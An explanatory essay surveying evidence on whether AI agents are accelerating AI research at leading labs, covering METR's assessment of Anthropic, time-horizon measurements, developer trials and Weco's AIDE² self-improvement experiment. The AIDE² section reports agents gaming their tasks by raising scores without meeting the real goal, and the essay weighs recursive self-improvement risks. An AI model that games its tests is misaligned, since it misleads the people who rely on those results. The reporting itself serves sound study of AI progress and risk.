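OpenAI counts how long its agents run. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used agents worth more than $600 a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Running time measures input, though, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach still adds a full workday to the total.

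Some of OpenAI's other figures come closer to measuring research results. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal. Researchers also ask one another for technical help less often, and one team stopped holding office hours because so few people came. Agents still need human direction. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up only a minimal share of what agents wrote. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

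In August, new security rules restricted work on OpenAI's most advanced model, Astra, and the chips allocated to training experiments on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved other training work onto the freed chips, and this work made up for about 85% of the drop. This suggests that chips were scarce enough to keep many experiments waiting. If so, more agents alone would have helped less than more chips.

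Both companies have reasons to publish impressive numbers. OpenAI repeats the 3.1 figure in *The work now within reach*, a post about how customers spend more as they find more value in its products. The companies also evaluate some of their own results, with Anthropic using Claude and OpenAI using an AI classifier to decide whether agents succeeded. But neither claims that research has sped up as much as coding. OpenAI writes that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as these measures. It says it now has an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

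### How much faster researchers work

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what eight times as much code means for a researcher's whole output. In a note published by METR (2026), he assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and that the new code is as good as the old. With a standard economic formula, output then rises by a factor of

8^0.5 = 2.83

The formula allows extra code to make up, at least partly, for a shortage of other work. Without that substitution, the amount of code could not have increased eightfold. If a researcher spends half their time coding and each project needs a fixed amount of code, then even instantaneous coding would let them complete at most twice as many projects, and so write at most twice as much code.

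Much of the extra code may have little value, however. One reader of the note reported on the forum LessWrong that easier coding let people test more product ideas, but that they found good ones about as often as before. Kwa says on the forum that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

Todd and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research put the gain from Mythos Preview much lower, at about 1.6-fold. Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes the evidence as extremely limited and criticises Anthropic's survey for capturing impressions that don't correspond to any particular measure of productivity.

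People are bad at judging how much time AI saves them. In 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* links this result to the models of early 2025.

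METR's follow-up, whose results appeared with its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), suggested the opposite. Developers from the first trial now needed about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, although both results were also consistent with no effect. The follow-up probably understates the benefit, because by then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most. Neither trial is much evidence about Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, where the models are far better and staff run many agents at once, but the gap between what developers believed and what was measured is a good reason to discount surveys.

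In May 2026, METR (2026) published a survey of technical workers who used AI tools. Their median estimates were a threefold increase in speed and a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. Value rises less than speed because people spend the time they save on less important tasks, or speed up some work that wasn't holding them up. METR sees reasons to doubt even the lower figures.

The same month, METR criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed, but mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests, that the model in question could not automate research in any key field. It found that the report itself did not support the conclusion. The survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted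 one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially, and dangerously, long before automating all of it.

### Longer tasks

METR's time horizons avoid the problem of self-reports because they are based on whether agents complete tasks. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete half of the tasks that took people about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half of those that took about 12 hours, an increase of seven or eight doublings. METR found that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR's tests could measure.

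By Todd's figures, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 14 hours at a 50% success rate but only one hour at 80%. If an agent were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of work, a 50% horizon of 14 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of four and a half hours. So the agent fails on some fairly short tasks much more often than one would expect from its 14-hour horizon, and a researcher who can't tell in advance which tasks those are has to check them all.

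Passing a test is also easier than producing useful work. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent agents' solutions that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark. The tasks that matter most for AI research are vaguer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the abilities that AI research needs were improving quickly and getting harder to measure.

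Even a perfectly measured horizon would not show how much agents have contributed to AI research, because it measures only what they can do. Its growth can speed up because companies use more chips or better training data, even if people do all the research.

### Google DeepMind's steady line

Google DeepMind uses AI about as widely as its competitors. In a statement quoted by Chan and colleagues, Google says it uses AI in almost all work involving coding, technical design or generating research ideas. Yet the company's October 2026 review of its own progress found no significant speed-up. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the production code, while the company's internal index of model capability kept rising at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above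 the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

A real company shows the same pattern as the ten-day project. Its report is also somewhat credible because a company that sells AI has little commercial reason to announce that AI is not speeding up its research, although it might want to reassure regulators.

A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind gave a different impression when he told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). He may have meant something that the October index does not capture, such as how often the company releases models, which can increase without the models improving any faster over a year. The company's agents may also have become more useful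 in the meantime. But if he meant that AI had already made capability rise faster by October, he contradicted his own company's measurement.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside investigation so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. Its staff interviewed around 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, including scores for models that Anthropic had not released. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

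METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

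The factor of two applies to well-specified tasks, but news coverage did not always mention this condition. Scripps News, in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), reported simply that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which are also the tasks on which training works best.

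The result also depends on how the data are analyzed. Other reasonable choices give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The scores of Anthropic's older models may understate their abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its models would be the better guide. METR could not determine which explanation is right.

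*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains why outsiders had trouble seeing the change. On a graph of only Anthropic's public models, progress could look like one jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding the unreleased models shows a steeper trend. In the spring, when Mythos Preview seemed to bring six months of progress in two, Todd offered several explanations. The jump might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of computing power, since the model cost about five times as much to use. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that by November METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

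METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. A 1.9-fold speed-up adds 0.9 times the old rate of progress, so AI would account for about 0.7 and other factors for about 0.2. For the 1.4-fold speed-up across all developers, AI would account for only about 0.3 of the extra 0.4, if the same percentage applied.

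Acceleration alone is not evidence of a feedback loop. *METR Time Horizons* points out that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed in early 2024, when agents could do very little research. Something other than automated research must have caused that speedup, and METR's comparison period begins just after it.

Outsiders cannot check a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic used its right to remove confidential information from the assessment. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted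 the analysis of bottlenecks.

The public version of an earlier Anthropic report had also sounded more certain than the private one. The public version stated in August 2026 that AI had made the company's research much faster but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

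METR's findings surprised some people who followed the subject closely. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, read the assessment as a sign that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz was surprised only by this reaction, because the companies had been saying much the same for months.

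### Looking for discoveries

Counting discoveries would avoid many of these difficulties. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had made discoveries more frequent. METR had earlier studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and separated the improvements made by people from those made by agents.

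Records like these measure results directly, but results in each field are evidence of something slightly different. If AI proves more theorems, mathematics is moving faster, but AI research may not be. More reports of security flaws may mean only that people can now search more software. New algorithms are the most relevant results, but they are also the ones AI companies have the strongest reason to keep secret. The public record could therefore stay flat while research inside the companies accelerates. If the record rises steeply, researchers need to know who or what made each discovery to tell whether the rise came from AI or from an influx of people and money.

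### An agent that rewrites its own code

The start-up Weco AI tested self-improvement directly, on a small scale. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, AIDE², which has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent edits code to improve a score, for example by training a better model, until it has spent a fixed amount of money. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's own code. AIDE² tests each new version on the same research tasks, using data the agent has never seen, and keeps the version only if it beats the best score so far.

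Only the scaffold around the language models changed. Because the budget was fixed, a new version could not outperform earlier ones by using more computing power.

In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. The system accepted seven, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own research agent, which took two years of human work to build, scored 0.749. In two more runs, the system accepted only two and four rewrites, so the first result may have been somewhat lucky.

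Most of the changes would make sense to an engineer. The original agent always built on its best solution, while the final one kept several approaches alive and switched when one stopped improving. It also replaced the full history of its attempts with a short summary, which on two benchmarks made its prompts about fifty times shorter and left more of the budget for new attempts. (One of its additions, a rule for ignoring lucky scores, never changed a single decision.)

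The gains carried over to other work. The final agent matched or beat Weco's human-built agent on four benchmarks not used in the selection, including one in weather forecasting, which the original tasks did not cover. On a separate set of tasks, the share of cases in which the agent cheated, by raising its score without achieving the real goal, fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. This is some evidence against the worry that self-improving agents will mostly learn to game their tests, though the researchers had designed the system to make gaming difficult.

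The experiment is weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion than its title suggests. An explosion requires improved agents to be better at making the next improvement, and the main run didn't test this. Weco's human-built agent did all the rewriting in that run, and the agent it rewrote got better but never took over the rewriting.

Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately and called it the ignition test. They took the best agent from the first half of the run and let it do the rewriting in three new runs of 50 steps each. The human-built agent did the rewriting in three other runs from the same starting point. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The improved agent seemed to get near its final score sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40, but the researchers call the result inconclusive because three runs per agent, all they could afford, are too few.

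The gains are real and they transfer, but nobody has shown that they compound. The accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, with no sign of speeding up. This fits Ord's expectation that agents will soon exhaust the gains from their scaffolds, but it is weak evidence either way because it comes from one run with a fixed rewriter.

### What researchers expected in 2025

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the others came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but in 16 interviews researchers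 raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned computing power as a possible limit.

Most participants expected AI to help with code first, then take over parts of the research, and finally run the whole cycle. They disagreed about how hard the last stage would be. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Fifteen participants distinguished between having good ideas and carrying them out, and they often thought having the ideas would be harder to automate. Two of them thought AI could easily produce ideas but would have trouble telling the good ones from the bad.

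The split between companies and universities has at least two explanations. One is that people at the companies had seen the newest models and watched earlier objections fail. Another is that they work where colleagues regularly discuss self-improving AI and investors reward optimism, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to take such jobs. An academic who raises the subject risks looking like a crackpot, as one student put it.

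Field and colleagues do not claim that their sample represents the profession. Of the 182 people they invited, 14% took part, and they found ten of the participants through personal contacts and recommendations. One researcher did the main coding of the answers alone, and Claude sorted participants into categories for the charts. The interviews predate most of the agents that the companies now describe. They are useful for the reasons people gave and for one prediction that matters to outsiders trying to measure progress. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release.

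### Which findings conflict

Many of the numbers seem to conflict only because they measure different things. Anthropic's fourfold gain per researcher is compatible with research going less than twice as fast. If researchers' work counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain makes research 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, times as fast. The 19% slowdown of 2025 and the later gains were measured with different models on different work. Google DeepMind's steady line and Anthropic's steeper one measure the same kind of quantity, but at different companies and with different indexes, so both can be right.

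The estimates for Anthropic are harder to reconcile. METR's factor of 1.9, with 80% of the acceleration due to AI, implies that AI made capability gains about 1.6 times as fast as they would otherwise have been. From that figure and the same weight of a third, one can calculate how much more productive Anthropic's researchers would have to be.

| Pace of capability gains since October 2025 | Productivity needed if research drives all capability gains | Productivity needed if research drives half |
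|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times the old pace | 4-fold | 11-fold |
| 1.4 times the old pace | 2-fold | 4-fold |

Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6-fold is too low for any of these cases. Kwa's 2.8-fold figure would be enough for the lower pace if research drives most of the gains. The staff poll's fourfold figure would be enough for the higher pace only if research drives nearly all of the gains, and nobody reports an elevenfold gain.

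Timing may explain part of the gap, since Greenblatt was judging models from the spring and METR's visit ended in late October. Agents may also help in ways the calculation leaves out, by choosing better experiments or reducing the compute each one needs, so that labs get more research from the same chips. If these don't explain the gap, either METR has attributed too much of the acceleration to AI or the index has risen faster than the abilities it is meant to track. The redacted evidence might help decide between these explanations.

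Even if METR is right about both the pace and the cause, the feedback loop may be too weak to sustain itself. Under Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a lasting 1.6-fold increase implies a loop strength of about 0.4, whereas self-sustaining acceleration requires more than 1. But the formula gives the long-run effect, and agents have been doing a substantial share of the research for less than a year. If the full effect has not yet appeared, the loop is stronger than 0.4, and progress at Anthropic would keep speeding up for a while even if its agents got no better at research.
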